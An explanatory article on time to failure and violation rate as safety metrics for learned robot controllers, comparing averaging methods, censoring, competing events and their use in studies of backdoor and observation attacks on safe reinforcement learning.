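# Time to failure as a safety metric for learned controllers, and why it can disagree with the violation rate

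## What is measured when a learned controller is tested for safety?

Time to failure is how long a machine under automatic control runs before it first breaks a safety rule. Researchers who test learned controllers sometimes report it beside a more familiar measure, the share of test runs in which the machine breaks the rule at all. A learned controller, which much of the literature calls a policy, is a function that turns observations into actions at each time step. A training process produces it, usually as a neural network, and no engineer writes out what it should do in each situation. Testers can learn little about where it will fail by inspecting the network, so most evidence about its safety comes from running it, normally in simulation, and recording what happens.

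### A robot, a goal and some hazards

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, OpenAI's set of simulated robot tasks. Its simplest robot, Point, moves on a flat floor, with one actuator for turning and another for driving forwards or backwards. Sensors measure the robot's own motion and how close various objects are in each direction. A green goal area lies somewhere on the floor, with hazards around it. The hazards are flat circles that the robot can drive across but should avoid.

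At each time step, the controller receives the sensor readings and outputs a pair of commands, and the simulator moves the robot a little. When the robot reaches the goal, the simulator places a new goal elsewhere and the run continues. Each run is called an episode and lasts at most 1,000 steps, a limit called the horizon. The safety constraint is that the robot stays out of the hazards, and each step that breaks this constraint is a violation. By default, Safety Gym assigns a cost of 1 to each violating step and 0 to every other step. The episode cost is the sum of these costs over the episode.

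Suppose the robot drives without a violation for 311 steps, clips a hazard on steps 312 to 320, and crosses another on steps 700 to 705. The 15 violating steps give an episode cost of 15 and a per-step violation rate (violating steps divided by all steps executed) of 1.5%. The first-violation time is 312. A tester who records only whether the episode contained a violation would record "yes". Time to failure summarizes first-violation times over many episodes, usually as an average, which can be computed in more than one way.

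Testing requires many episodes because Safety Gym changes the layout at the start of each one. A controller that gets through one layout safely may fail to do so in the next.

### Reward under a limit on cost

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The designer specifies a reward, in this case for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it, and the training algorithm adjusts the controller so as to collect more. Safe reinforcement learning adds a limit on cost. In the form that Ray and colleagues used, the problem is to

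maximise E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d,

where r and c are the reward and cost at each step, T is the last step, E is the average over episodes, and d is a limit that a human chooses. Theoretical treatments often write the sums as endless and discounted. Training and testing still use finite episodes as standard, as Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability Exploration of Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems via STL Mining*, point out.

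Ray and colleagues argue that nobody can work out in advance how large a penalty to subtract from the reward when the robot enters a hazard. If the penalty is too small, the controller learns to drive through hazards, and if it is too large, the controller may learn nothing useful. By setting a limit instead, the designer can specify the requirement directly.

They set d at 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) kept that limit when they rebuilt the benchmark in *Safety-Gymnasium*. The developers describe the original version, on Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Navigation* page, as widely used but unmaintained. On the first constrained level of the Goal task, the Point robot earned an average reward of 26.3 at an episode cost of 48.2 under PPO, a standard algorithm with no cost limit. Under TRPO-Lagrangian, a similar algorithm that adjusts a penalty during training until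 the cost meets the limit, it earned 19.0 at a cost of 22.9, which counts as safe by the benchmark's rule.

It still spends an average of about 23 steps per episode inside hazards. Very different behaviour can produce the same average. For example, one controller might spend exactly 25 steps in hazards in every episode, while another avoids hazards in 39 out of 40 episodes and spends all 1,000 steps of the remaining episode in one. Both meet the limit and have the same average episode cost and per-step violation rate, but the share of episodes with a violation is 100% for the first and 2.5% for the second.

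### Four tasks, and what breaks the rule in each

*Backdoor Attacks on Safe Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Jiang, Liu and Kong, contains some of the most detailed published figures on time to failure. Cyber-physical systems are machines that computers steer through sensors and actuators. Jiang, Liu and Kong tested controllers for the Point robot on the Goal, Push, Button and Circle tasks. The constraint differs between tasks, and somewhat between versions of the same task.

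- In Goal, the robot violates the constraint by entering a hazard. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* has eight hazards at level 1, plus one fragile vase that the robot may hit for free. Level 2 has ten hazards and ten vases, and there the vases count. Jiang and colleagues used a map with three hazards.
- In Push, the robot must shove a yellow box into the goal area, so it first has to reach the box and then has to steer around the hazards while pushing. Entering a hazard is again the violation. Level 1 in Safety-Gymnasium also contains a pillar, which carries no cost.
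- In Button, the robot must touch whichever of several buttons is currently lit. Pressing a wrong button is a violation, and so is entering a hazard. Safety-Gymnasium's *Button* adds gremlins, small moving objects that the robot must not touch. It also suspends the cost for wrong buttons for ten steps after each correct press, so a wrong press in that window goes uncounted.
- In Circle, the robot earns reward for driving fast around a large circle, but boundary walls cut off part of that circle. Going outside them is the violation. Ji and colleagues write the cost as 1 whenever the robot's sideways position exceeds a fixed limit. A robot that followed the whole circle would keep leaving the permitted strip, and the best lawful path runs along straight segments instead.

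Ray and colleagues included Circle only for debugging and left it out of their benchmark. In the later version, Safety-Gymnasium, Circle is a full task with two or four walls. Its episodes last 500 steps, while those of the other three tasks last 1,000. A first violation at step 400 is therefore late in a Circle episode but before the midpoint of a Goal episode.

These differences limit how well raw numbers can be compared across papers. Two papers may both report results "on Goal" when one used three hazards and the other eight, so a gap between their results can't be attributed to the controllers.

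### The violation rate

The violation rate is the share of episodes with at least one violation. Jiang and colleagues measured it over 1,000 episodes on each task.

The measure fits the way they define safety. They write each constraint in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how measurements change over time. For Goal, the safety part is G[0,T](d_c > r_c), which means that the distance d_c to the closest hazard stays above a threshold r_c at every step from 0 to T. A single bad step makes the whole episode unsafe, and further bad steps don't change that result. The violation rate is the proportion of episodes that are unsafe.

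The violation rate tends to become the headline number because it is easy to understand. A reader who knows nothing about the task can take a rate of 30% as the chance that a run goes wrong. An episode cost of 30 is harder to interpret because it depends on what the designer penalizes and how long the robot stays in a hazard. The rate is also easy to estimate well. With 1,000 independent episodes and a true rate of 30%, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points.

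The Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium papers instead rank algorithms mainly by episode cost. Ray and colleagues add a "cost rate", the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. They acknowledge that a training run with large swings in cost can score the same as a steady one. Fan and colleagues, who study attacks, divide the average episode cost by the size of the disturbance the attacker may apply. A paper may call one controller "safer" than another based on any of these measures.

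A yes-or-no verdict also discards information. An episode with one violating step counts the same as an episode with 500. The verdict omits severity, and some of that information is lost before the rate is even computed. Ji and colleagues object that the original Safety Gym's default cost of 0 or 1 treats a nudged vase and a vase sent flying as the same event. The verdict also omits timing, so a robot that enters a hazard on step 3 and one that does so on step 990 each add one episode to the count.

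The violation rate also depends on the horizon. If the same controller runs for twice as many steps from the same starts, the share of episodes with a violation can only stay the same or rise, so a violation rate is hard to interpret without a stated horizon.

### Stopping at the first violation, or carrying on

Testers can either stop an episode at the first violation or let it continue. Stopping makes sense when the violation represents a crash that would wreck the machine. Testers then record whether each episode had a violation and, if so, the step at which it happened. If the cost at each step is 0 or 1, the total cost of an episode stopped this way is at most 1.

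Testers can instead let the episode run to the horizon and add up the cost. This records every violating step, so they can still find the first one. Safety-Gymnasium's four tasks work this way by default. The documentation lists the step limit as the only way a Goal episode ends, so a robot that enters a hazard at step 50 continues for another 950 steps and may collect more goals and more violations.

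The formal definition in Jiang and colleagues' study is closer to the stopping rule. It describes a sequence of actions that ends in the state that breaks the constraint.

### Controllers under attack

Much of the evidence on time to failure comes from deliberately compromised controllers. In an observation attack, an adversary slightly falsifies the sensor readings that reach a trained controller so that it chooses harmful actions. In a backdoor attack, an adversary tampers with the training so that the controller behaves normally until a particular condition arises, then acts to break the constraint.

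Older research on attacks mostly measured how much reward the victim lost, which is a poor guide to safety. Jiang, Liu and Kong, in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of an autonomous vehicle that should reach a target quickly and avoid obstacles. An attack that cuts its reward may make it arrive late or steer away from the target without causing a collision. Fan and colleagues add that an attack that breaks the safety constraint may even raise the reward. This is plausible in a task like Circle, where the most rewarding route crosses forbidden ground. Attack studies of this kind therefore need to measure safety itself. The backdoor study reports two such measures, the violation rate and the time to failure. A strong attack is usually understood to have a high violation rate and a low time to failure.

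Violation rate and time to failure can rank controllers differently. Suppose we test two controllers on Goal for 1,000 episodes each, with a horizon of 1,000 steps. Controller A breaks the constraint in 60% of its episodes, and in those episodes the first violation comes after about 400 steps on average. Controller B breaks it in 20% of its episodes, after about 50 steps on average. A has three times the violation rate, but B is worse by time to failure because it fails eight times as soon when it fails. Both measurements are correct, so an engineer choosing one of the controllers for a real robot still has to decide which is less safe.

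## How is time to failure defined and averaged?

The times of 400 and 50 steps for controllers A and B are averages over failing episodes only. Researchers also average over all episodes, or divide the total running time by the number of failures. These methods can give results that differ by a factor of more than 20 on the same test runs, so readers need to know which one the testers used.

### The first-violation time

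Let c_t be the cost at step t of an episode. The first-violation time is

T = min{t : c_t > 0},

with T = ∞ if the controller would never break the constraint, however long the episode ran. *Test-Driven Agentic Framework for Reliable Robot Controller* (2026) has the same notation for a different event, the first round in which a program generates a robot controller that passes every test. There the value is infinite if no controller passes within the allowed number of rounds. In a safety test, an episode that reaches the horizon H without a violation shows only that T is greater than H. The violation might have come one step later, or never.

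F(t) = P(T ≤ t) is the share of episodes with a violation by step t. The survival function, S(t) = 1 − F(t), is the share still without one. The violation rate is F(H), the value of F at the horizon H, while time to failure depends on how F rises up to H. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) derives the usual summary numbers of a robot test from one such curve. It tests robot arms that move objects from one bin to another, so its T is the time to a success, but the same mathematics applies to time to failure.

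T has a value only if the failure happens at an identifiable step. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) defines failure for a whole attempt. For example, a robot that should pick up a cup fails if its total reward stays below a threshold. Testers then don't have to label individual steps, but T has no obvious value. With a constraint such as staying out of hazards, T has a clear value because testers can check for a violation at every step.

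### Three averages of the same ten episodes

Suppose a tester runs ten episodes with a horizon of 1,000 steps. Three have their first violation at steps 40, 60 and 200, and the other seven reach the horizon without one. The violation rate is 30%. The time to failure could be any of the following:

| Average | Calculation | Result in steps | Result if no episode fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over failures | (40 + 60 + 200) / 3 | 100 | undefined |
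| Restricted mean | (40 + 60 + 200 + 7 × 1,000) / 10 | 730 | 1,000 |
| Total steps per failure | 7,300 / 3 | about 2,433 | no finite estimate |

The mean over failures, E[T | T ≤ H], measures how soon failure occurs in the episodes that fail. The safe episodes don't affect it, so the mean would still be 100 if there were 700 of them instead of seven.

The restricted mean is E[min(T, H)], the average number of failure-free steps up to the horizon. It equals the area under the survival curve:

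E[min(T, H)] = S(0) + S(1) + … + S(H − 1).

In the example, the curve stays at 1 for 40 steps, at 0.9 for the next 20, at 0.8 for the next 140 and at 0.7 for the last 800. The areas are 40, 18, 112 and 560, which add up to 730.

The third calculation counts the steps in each run up to the first violation or the horizon, whichever comes first, and divides the total by the number of failures. This estimates E[T], the average time to failure with no horizon, but only if the hazard is constant. The hazard is the probability of a violation at the next step, given none so far. If it is always h, the average time to failure is 1/h. With three failures in 7,300 steps, the estimate of h is about 0.00041, and the estimated average time to failure is about 2,433 steps.

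The example data fit that assumption poorly. With a constant hazard of 0.00041, about 34% of episodes would fail within 1,000 steps, but only about 8% would fail within the first 200. If three episodes failed within 1,000 steps, the chance that all three failed in the first 200 would be a little over 1%. This controller seems to fail mostly near the start, and an episode that survives the first few hundred steps may be much safer than the average implies.

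A reader can convert between the three if the paper states the horizon and every safe episode runs that long. Write p for the violation rate, M for the mean over failures and R for the restricted mean. Then

R = pM + (1 − p)H,

and the total steps per failure are R/p. Controller A, which fails in 60% of its episodes after 400 steps on average, has a restricted mean of 640 steps and runs for about 1,067 steps per failure. Controller B, which fails in 20% after 50 steps, has 810 and 4,050. B was worse by the mean over failures, but it is better by both of these measures, in agreement with the violation rate. Much of the conflict in that example therefore comes from leaving out the safe episodes.

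Time to failure can still disagree with the violation rate when the average includes every episode. If one controller fails in 30% of episodes, always at step 10, and another fails in 40%, always at step 900, their restricted means are 703 and 960, so the second controller has the longer time to failure even though it fails more often.

### The reliability engineers' version

The term "time to failure" comes from reliability engineering, the study of how long equipment works before it breaks. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines *operating time to failure* (2024) as the time from first use, or from return to service, until failure. The mean, usually abbreviated MTTF, is the expected value of that time. According to a note in Electropedia's *mean operating time to failure* (2015), the MTTF equals one divided by the failure rate if the rate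 is constant and the item is not repairable.

Two related terms apply to equipment that engineers repair and return to service. Electropedia's *mean operating time between failures* (2015), or MTBF, is only for repairable items. Electropedia's *mean operating time to first failure* (2015) covers only the first failure, which makes it the closest match for a controller whose episodes continue after a violation. None of these definitions includes a horizon or leaves out the items that last longest, so a mean taken only over the failures in a fixed-length test is a different quantity from an MTTF, even though the two share a name.

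Engineers can rarely wait for every item to fail. The National Research Council's *Reliability Metrics* (2015) describes the customary estimate of the MTBF as the total time on test divided by the number of observed failures. Roltsch (2024), a reliability engineer, writes that government and industry have used this "classical MTBF test" widely for 50 years. The test assumes that the times between failures follow an exponential distribution, which is the continuous-time version of a constant hazard.

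Assuming a constant failure rate can produce odd numbers. *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217* (Peter, Das and Pecht, 2015) reports that the 1965 edition of the US military's handbook for predicting electronics failures gave every monolithic integrated circuit the same constant rate of 0.4 failures per million hours. This implies a mean time to failure of 2.5 million hours, or about 285 years, at a time when integrated circuits were less than ten years old. The paper also reports that a later extrapolation of the handbook's model from a 4K memory chip to a 64K chip gave a mean time between failures of 13 seconds.

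A mean time to failure can validly exceed the length of the test. IADC Lexicon's *Mean Time to Failure* reproduces a note from an oil and gas standard that the MTTF can be longer or shorter than a system's design life. In the example, episodes of at most 1,000 steps validly give a mean of 2,433 steps. This figure is a failure rate expressed as a time, and the test provides no direct evidence about what the controller would do at step 2,000.

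### Episodes that end without a violation

An episode is censored if observation ends before any violation. In the example, seven episodes are censored at step 1,000. Kubota, Takahashi and Saito (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring*, represent such data with two numbers per case. One is the observed time, which is the earlier of the true survival time and the censoring time. The other indicates whether the event occurred.

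Dropping the censored episodes leaves the mean over failures. This mean describes the failing runs reasonably well, but it underestimates how long the controller lasts because it leaves out the longest episodes. It also depends heavily on the horizon. Suppose the horizon were 2,000 steps, and two of the seven safe episodes then failed at steps 1,500 and 1,900. The mean over failures would rise from 100 to 740, although the controller is the same. The total steps per failure would rise only from 2,433 to 2,740.

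Censoring at the horizon H doesn't affect the restricted mean, because an episode that reaches H contributes exactly H, whatever would have happened afterwards. Leete, Kallus and colleagues (2019) take the same approach in *Balanced Policy Evaluation and Learning for Right Censored Data*, where they study how long HIV patients stay on one combination of drugs. They cap each patient's time at the maximum follow-up, but they still have to correct for patients who drop out of the study before then.

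Robot tests can lose episodes early too. Suppose a software crash ends two of the seven safe episodes, one at step 50 and one at step 150. The Kaplan-Meier estimator uses each of these episodes for as long as it lasted. For every step t_j at which at least one violation occurs, let n_j be the number of episodes under observation and free of violations just before that step, and d_j the number that fail there. The estimated survival function is the product

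Ŝ(t) = ∏ (1 − d_j/n_j), over all t_j ≤ t.

*Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (2026) applies the formula to the lifetimes of machines, and *OSCAR* (2026) applies it to obstacles in a robot's path. When OSCAR's robot stops waiting for an obstacle to clear and takes another route, we know only that the obstacle stayed longer than the robot waited. Such an observation counts towards n_j until the robot leaves and never counts towards d_j.

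For the ten episodes with two crashes, the calculation is short:

| Step | What happens | Episodes at risk | Factor | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | violation | 10 | 9/10 | 0.900 |
| 50 | crash | | | 0.900 |
| 60 | violation | 8 | 7/8 | 0.788 |
| 150 | crash | | | 0.788 |
| 200 | violation | 6 | 5/6 | 0.656 |

The estimated violation rate by step 1,000 is 34.4%, and the area under the curve gives a restricted mean of about 693 steps. Dropping the two crashed episodes would change these figures to 37.5% and about 663 steps. Assuming that both episodes would have stayed safe to the end would give 30% and 730 steps, while counting them as violations would give 50% and 550 steps. Kubota and colleagues show that treating censoring times as event times, as this last method does, systematically underestimates survival, and that the error grows as censoring gets heavier.

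Without the crashes, the factors would be 9/10, 8/9 and 7/8, and their product would be 0.7, the share of safe episodes. The estimator equals this share when every safe episode reaches the horizon.

The method assumes that the episodes cut short would have failed at the same rate as the others. A software crash unrelated to the robot's behaviour probably meets this condition. The assumption does not hold when an operator stops a run because the robot is about to hit something, and the estimated survival is then too high. It also does not fit a competing event, such as reaching a goal that ends the episode, because no violation can follow.

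Arkhangelskiy makes a similar distinction for time to success. A robot that runs out of time might have placed the object if given longer, so PhAIL keeps the attempt in the data as censored. A robot that loses the object outside its workspace can no longer succeed, so that attempt gets T = ∞ and counts as 240 seconds, the time limit, in the restricted mean.

### Which average do researchers report?

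Jiang and colleagues define "time to fail" as the average time step at which the agent violates safety, and report it with a standard deviation. The wording suggests that the average includes only episodes with a violation, and the published numbers confirm this. One attack on the Goal task has a violation rate of 28.9% and a time to failure of 71.8 steps. Another attack on the same task has a time to failure of 155.8 steps, so the horizon must be at least 156. If the 71.1% of episodes without a violation were included, with the horizon as their time to failure, the first attack's average would be at least 110 steps instead of 71.8. Dividing total steps by the number of failures would give an even higher figure.

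The choice matters as much here as in the ten-episode example. If the episodes ran for Safety Gym's usual 1,000 steps, the restricted mean for the first attack would be about 732 steps, but the number of steps per failure would be about 2,532.

*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study that Jiang and colleagues use as a baseline, defines time to failure somewhat differently. Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues put backdoors into controllers that play Atari games, triggered by a small patch of pixels in the corner of the screen. To measure time to failure, they switch the trigger on at a random moment in the game and count the consecutive screens until the player loses a life. In Breakout, the three attacked controllers lasted between 20 and 26 screens on average, while a normal controller lasted 723 with the same patch on display. About 20 screens pass between one hit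 of the ball and the next, so the attacked controllers typically missed the ball at about their next chance to hit it.

By this definition, every trial continues until a failure, so no trial is censored and the mean over failures is the mean over all trials. Time is counted from the start of the attack, whereas time steps in an episode are normally counted from the start of the episode. The survey *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the metric as the number of consecutive states that an attacker must disturb to cause a complete failure. It calls the three measures in TrojDRL, including this one, insufficient for the wide range of attacks and defences.

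*Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis by Nodari (2023), reports both an average failure rate and an average time-to-failure. The controllers receive signals about events in a simulated grid of rooms, and the attacks hide or falsify those signals. In the Symbol World task, a controller must read an instruction and collect the right symbol. It fails if it collects a wrong symbol or uses up all 500 steps. Both outcomes are failures of the task, and there is no separate safety constraint.

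Nodari averages the failure times for each controller and then averages across controllers. The formula divides by the total number of controllers and doesn't specify how to treat one that never fails, but the results show that Nodari must have left such controllers out. With 10% of the signals hidden at random, ten controllers had a combined failure rate of 0.01% over 1,000 episodes each, or one failure in 10,000 episodes. The average time to failure was 18 steps. It would have been 1.8 if the nine controllers that never failed had counted as zeros, and about 452 if they had counted as 500 steps. Where no controller failed, the table has a dash.

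A different attack on the same ten controllers hid every instance of a chosen signal and made them fail in 47% of episodes. All of these failures were time-outs, so the average time to failure is the time limit of 500 steps. By time to failure alone, this attack, which caused thousands of failures, looks far weaker than the one whose average of 18 steps comes from a single failure.

Robotics researchers use both conventions when they measure time to success. *To Err is Robotic* (2024) counts each failed attempt at lifting an object as taking the maximum number of steps, which makes the average a restricted mean. A recovery method reduced this mean from 205 to 162 steps across three versions of the task. *Failure-aware Policy Learning for Self-assessable Robotics Tasks* (2023) instead averages the number of tries over successful cases only, with a limit of five tries. A method that solves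 only the easy cases could do well on this second measure, so the accompanying success rate matters.

Studies of walking and running robots often avoid the problem because the robot eventually falls in every run. *On the mechanical contribution of head stabilization to passive dynamics* (2020) notes that, on randomly uneven ground, the probability of a fall approaches 1 over time. *How to run on rough terrains* (2018) can therefore define the mean number of steps to failure as an ordinary average, the sum of n × P(failure at step n) over all n. These steps are footsteps, each of which spans many controller time steps. For a learned walking controller in *Mesh Based Analysis of Low Fractal Dimension Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2020), the average over 2,500 simulated runs was 85 footsteps, while an approximate mathematical model predicted 110.2.

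Some benchmarks collect first-violation times without reporting them. In *MPC-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Verifiable Model-Free Control*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2023) ran 10,000 trials per system and ended each trial early if the controller broke a constraint. They report the percentage of trials that ended this way, along with running costs. On a task that involves balancing a pole on a moving cart, two conventional controllers that planned two steps ahead both failed in 100% of trials. Average time to failure could distinguish these controllers where the violation rate can't, and all three averages would be equal because every trial failed.

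### A long time for the controller, a short time for the attack

A longer time to failure is better for a controller. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) proposes the time or distance before a vehicle is damaged as a test measure, with lower values indicating weaker robustness. Attack studies treat a shorter time as better, so the smallest number in Jiang and colleagues' table is the attacker's best result.

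Attack studies also count other kinds of steps. *The Faults in Our Pi Stars* (2018), a review of security in deep reinforcement learning, describes the number of steps an attacker needs to achieve an objective as a popular metric. These steps may be training epochs or whole episodes. A low count then means that the attack takes little preparation, but it doesn't measure how soon the victim fails once the attack begins.

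A longer mean over failures doesn't always indicate a safer controller. Suppose an engineer improves the controller in the ten-episode example so that the episode that failed at step 200 now stays safe and the other nine don't change. The violation rate falls from 30% to 20%, and the restricted mean rises from 730 to 810. But the mean over failures drops from 100 to 50, because the only remaining failures are at steps 40 and 60. The restricted mean can't fall in this way, because delaying or preventing a violation never reduces min(T, H).

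## Why can a controller fail often but late, or rarely but early?

When the engineer in the ten-episode example prevented the failure at step 200, the violation rate improved but the mean over failures got worse. The two can move in opposite directions because the violation rate is the height of the curve F(t) at the horizon, while the mean over failures depends on whether the curve rises mostly early or late.

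### Height and shape

Divide the whole curve by p, the violation rate, so that it ends at 1. The rescaled curve G(t) = F(t)/p is the share of the failing episodes that have failed by step t. The mean over failures, M, is the area above it:

M = [1 − G(0)] + [1 − G(1)] + … + [1 − G(H − 1)].

M does not depend on the height p, so if F were half as high at every step, the violation rate would halve and M would stay the same. In the ten-episode example, F rises by 0.1 at steps 40, 60 and 200, so G rises by 1/3 each time. M, the area above G, is therefore 40 + 20 × 2/3 + 140 × 1/3 = 100 steps.

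It follows that any violation rate can occur with any mean over failures. To show this for a rate p above 0 and a step m between 1 and H, we can use a controller that always drives straight ahead. We put a hazard across its path, m steps away, in a randomly chosen share p of the layouts and leave the others empty. F is then 0 before step m and p from step m onwards, so the violation rate is p and the mean over failures is m. For example, a controller can fail in 1% of episodes at step 990, or in 99% of them at step 10.

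Medical statisticians have the same problem when a treatment cures some patients, who then never experience the event under study. Dobler and Musta (2023), in *A two-sample comparison of mean survival times of uncured sub-populations*, split F into the share of patients who are not cured and a curve for those patients alone. They describe the mean survival time of the uncured patients as "potentially completely unrelated to the cure fraction". In the systematic review *Competing-Risk Cure Models* (2026), the incidence is the part of such a model that determines whether the event can occur, and the latency is the part that determines when.

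Dobler and Musta recommend comparing the two parts separately, because which treatment scores better on a single combined number can depend on the length of the study. In their example, treatment A cures 20% of patients, and the rest live for 24 months on average. Treatment B cures nobody, but its patients live for 60 months on average. All deaths occur within 120 months. The restricted mean is 43.2 months for A and 60 for B in a 120-month study, but 67.2 for A and still 60 for B in a 240-month study. A controller's restricted mean can depend on the horizon in the same way.

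Their method requires a study long enough that anyone who hasn't had the event by the end counts as cured. Robot tests are rarely that long, so extending the horizon can change both p and M.

### A constant hazard ties the two numbers together

The violation rate and the mean over failures do agree in one simple case. Suppose the hazard is h at every step and only a violation or the horizon ends the test. An episode survives t steps with probability (1 − h)^t, so the violation rate is

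p = 1 − (1 − h)^H.

The restricted mean R is the area under the survival curve, a geometric series:

R = 1 + (1 − h) + … + (1 − h)^(H − 1) = p/h.

Since R = pM + (1 − p)H, the mean over failures is

M = 1/h − H(1 − p)/p.

For a horizon of 1,000 steps, three hazards give these results:

| Hazard per step | Violation rate | Mean over failures | Restricted mean | True mean time, no horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
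| 0.0001 | 9.5% | 492 | 952 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 63% | 418 | 632 | 1,000 |
| 0.005 | 99% | 193 | 199 | 200 |

The three controllers rank in the same order in every column. The first controller lasts ten times as long as the second on average, but its mean over failures is only 18% higher.

The reason is that the mean over failures levels off near half the horizon. When failures are rare, nearly every episode is still running at step 900, so a first violation is almost as likely at step 900 as at step 1. The failure times therefore spread almost evenly over the 1,000 steps, and their average is close to 500.5. When hH is small, a good approximation is

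M ≈ (H + 1)/2 − hH²/12.

If a developer cut the hazard from 0.0001 to 0.00001, the true mean time to failure would rise from 10,000 steps to 100,000, and the violation rate would drop from 9.5% to 1.0%. The mean over failures would rise by fewer than eight steps, because for a controller that rarely fails, it depends more on the length of the test than on the controller.

These formulas also give a check on published results, because with a constant hazard the violation rate and the horizon determine the mean over failures. Controller A from the first example fails in 60% of its 1,000-step episodes. With a constant hazard, its mean over failures would be about 425 steps, close to the actual 400. Controller B fails in 20% of its episodes, so its mean would be about 480 steps, but it is actually 50. Either B's failures cluster near the start, or something else ends its episodes early. A mean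 well above half the horizon would suggest that the hazard rises during the episode.

Some walking robots have a nearly constant hazard. In *First Passage Value*, Saglam and Byl (2018) model a robot and its terrain as a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Often the states of the runs that have not yet failed soon settle into a fixed distribution, after which the chance of failing at the next step is constant. The paper's example is a game that ends when a coin that lands heads 1% of the time comes up heads twice in a row. The game lasts 10,100 flips on average if the last flip was tails and 10,000 if it was heads, so the start hardly matters. The standard deviation of the length almost equals the mean, as it does whenever the hazard is constant and small.

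### A race between the goal and a violation

In many tests the episode also ends when the robot reaches its goal. Reaching the goal is then a competing event, and a controller that finishes quickly has less time to break the constraint.

Suppose that at every step the robot has a probability v of a violation and a probability g of reaching the goal. The probability that the episode ends in a violation at step t is

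v(1 − v − g)^(t − 1).

Summing the probability of a violation at step t over all t, with no horizon, gives a violation rate of v/(v + g). Dividing that probability by the violation rate gives (v + g)(1 − v − g)^(t − 1), which is the distribution of failure times for a constant hazard of v + g and has a mean of 1/(v + g). The same calculation for the goal gives the same distribution, so episodes that end in a violation last as long on average as episodes that end in success.

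| | Fast controller | Slow controller |
|---|---|---|
| Violation hazard v | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Goal hazard g | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Violation rate | 20% | 50% |
| Mean over failures | 100 steps | 500 steps |
| Steps run per violation | 500 | 1,000 |

The fast controller fails less often than the slow one, but sooner. In 1,000 episodes, it would run for about 100,000 steps and have 200 violations, while the slow controller would run for 500,000 steps and have 500. The fast controller therefore has twice as many violations per step, and fewer of its episodes end in failure only because it finishes them in fewer steps.

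A horizon changes the figures for the slow controller. Martinuka, von Cube and colleagues (2023), in *Target Trial Emulation Using Hospital-Based Observational Data*, give the continuous-time version of the formula for the probability of one event by time t, which in the notation used here is

F(t) = v/(v + g) × [1 − exp(−(v + g)t)].

With a horizon of 1,000 steps, the slow controller's violation rate is about 43%, and its failures occur after about 344 steps on average. The fast controller's figures hardly change because almost all of its episodes have ended by then.

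Hospital data show the same effect, with death in hospital as the failure and discharge as the competing event. Wolkewitz and Schumacher (2016), in *Neuraminidase Inhibitors and Hospital Mortality in British Patients with H1N1 Influenza A*, reanalysed the records of 1,391 patients, some treated with an antiviral drug. The daily risk of death was about 1% for treated patients and 0.8% for untreated patients. Yet only 5.4% of the treated patients died in hospital, compared with 6.9% of those who never received the drug. Treated patients left hospital about three days earlier on average, so they faced the daily risk for less time. Only 80 patients died, and neither the daily risks nor the total deaths differed significantly, so the data illustrate the arithmetic but do not establish an effect of the drug.

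Wolkewitz, Vonberg and colleagues (2008) found the effect in the other direction in *Risk factors for the development of nosocomial pneumonia and mortality*, a study of 1,876 intensive care admissions. Patients who arrived with pneumonia had 0.72 times the death hazard of other patients, which was not a significant difference, and 0.61 times the discharge hazard. Because the discharge hazard was reduced more than the death hazard, a larger share of these patients eventually died in intensive care. Likewise, a controller that became slightly safer per step but much slower to finish its task would have a higher violation rate.

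An attack on a controller can raise the violation rate by lowering g or by raising v. Suppose a controller has v = 0.001 and g = 0.009, which gives a violation rate of 10% and a mean time to failure, taken over failed runs, of 100 steps. One attack confuses the robot and lowers g to 0.003 without changing v. The violation rate rises to 25% and the mean to 250 steps. Another attack pushes the robot towards hazards and raises v to 0.003, with g still at 0.009. The violation rate is again 25%, but the mean falls to 83 steps, so only the time to failure distinguishes the two attacks.

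Jiang and colleagues used this kind of stopping rule in their study of observation attacks. They ran 500 episodes per setting, and each ended at the goal, at a violation or at the horizon. Before any attack, the controller for the Goal task reached the goal in more than 95% of episodes and broke the constraint in fewer than 2%. Under the strongest attack, it reached the goal in 19.6% and broke the constraint in 74.6%. If both hazards are constant, the violation rate divided by the goal rate estimates v/g, which rose from at most about 0.02 to 3.8. The tables contain no times, so we can't tell how much of the change came from a higher v and how much from a lower g. Elsewhere in the tables, one attack has a violation rate of 30.6% and a goal rate of 80.8%. These add up to more than 100%, which the stopping rule makes impossible, so at least one is probably a misprint.

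Analysts can also make the mistake of treating episodes that reach the goal as censored. With enough data, a Kaplan-Meier estimate would then put the probability of a violation within 1,000 steps at 86% for the fast controller and 63% for the slow one, reversing the order of their violation rates in the test. It estimates what would happen if reaching the goal no longer ended the episode, which matters for a robot that will work without a break. The tutorial *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* warns that this mistake leads to overestimates. In its simulated data, 30% of cases had actually had one of the events by time 32.1, but the mistaken method put that point at 25.1 and the correct one at 35.2. The tutorial recommends always reporting the curve for the competing event as well, which for a robot is the share of episodes that have reached the goal by each step.

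### Dangerous start states

Failures can be rare but early when a few of the test layouts are much harder than the rest. Suppose 5% of layouts put a hazard directly in front of a moving robot, which hits it at about step 10, and the controller handles all the others perfectly. The violation rate is 5% and the mean time to failure, over failed runs, is 10 steps. If the controller instead had the same chance of failure at every step, the same violation rate would give a mean of about 496. Fixing half of the dangerous layouts would halve the violation rate but leave the mean at 10 steps.

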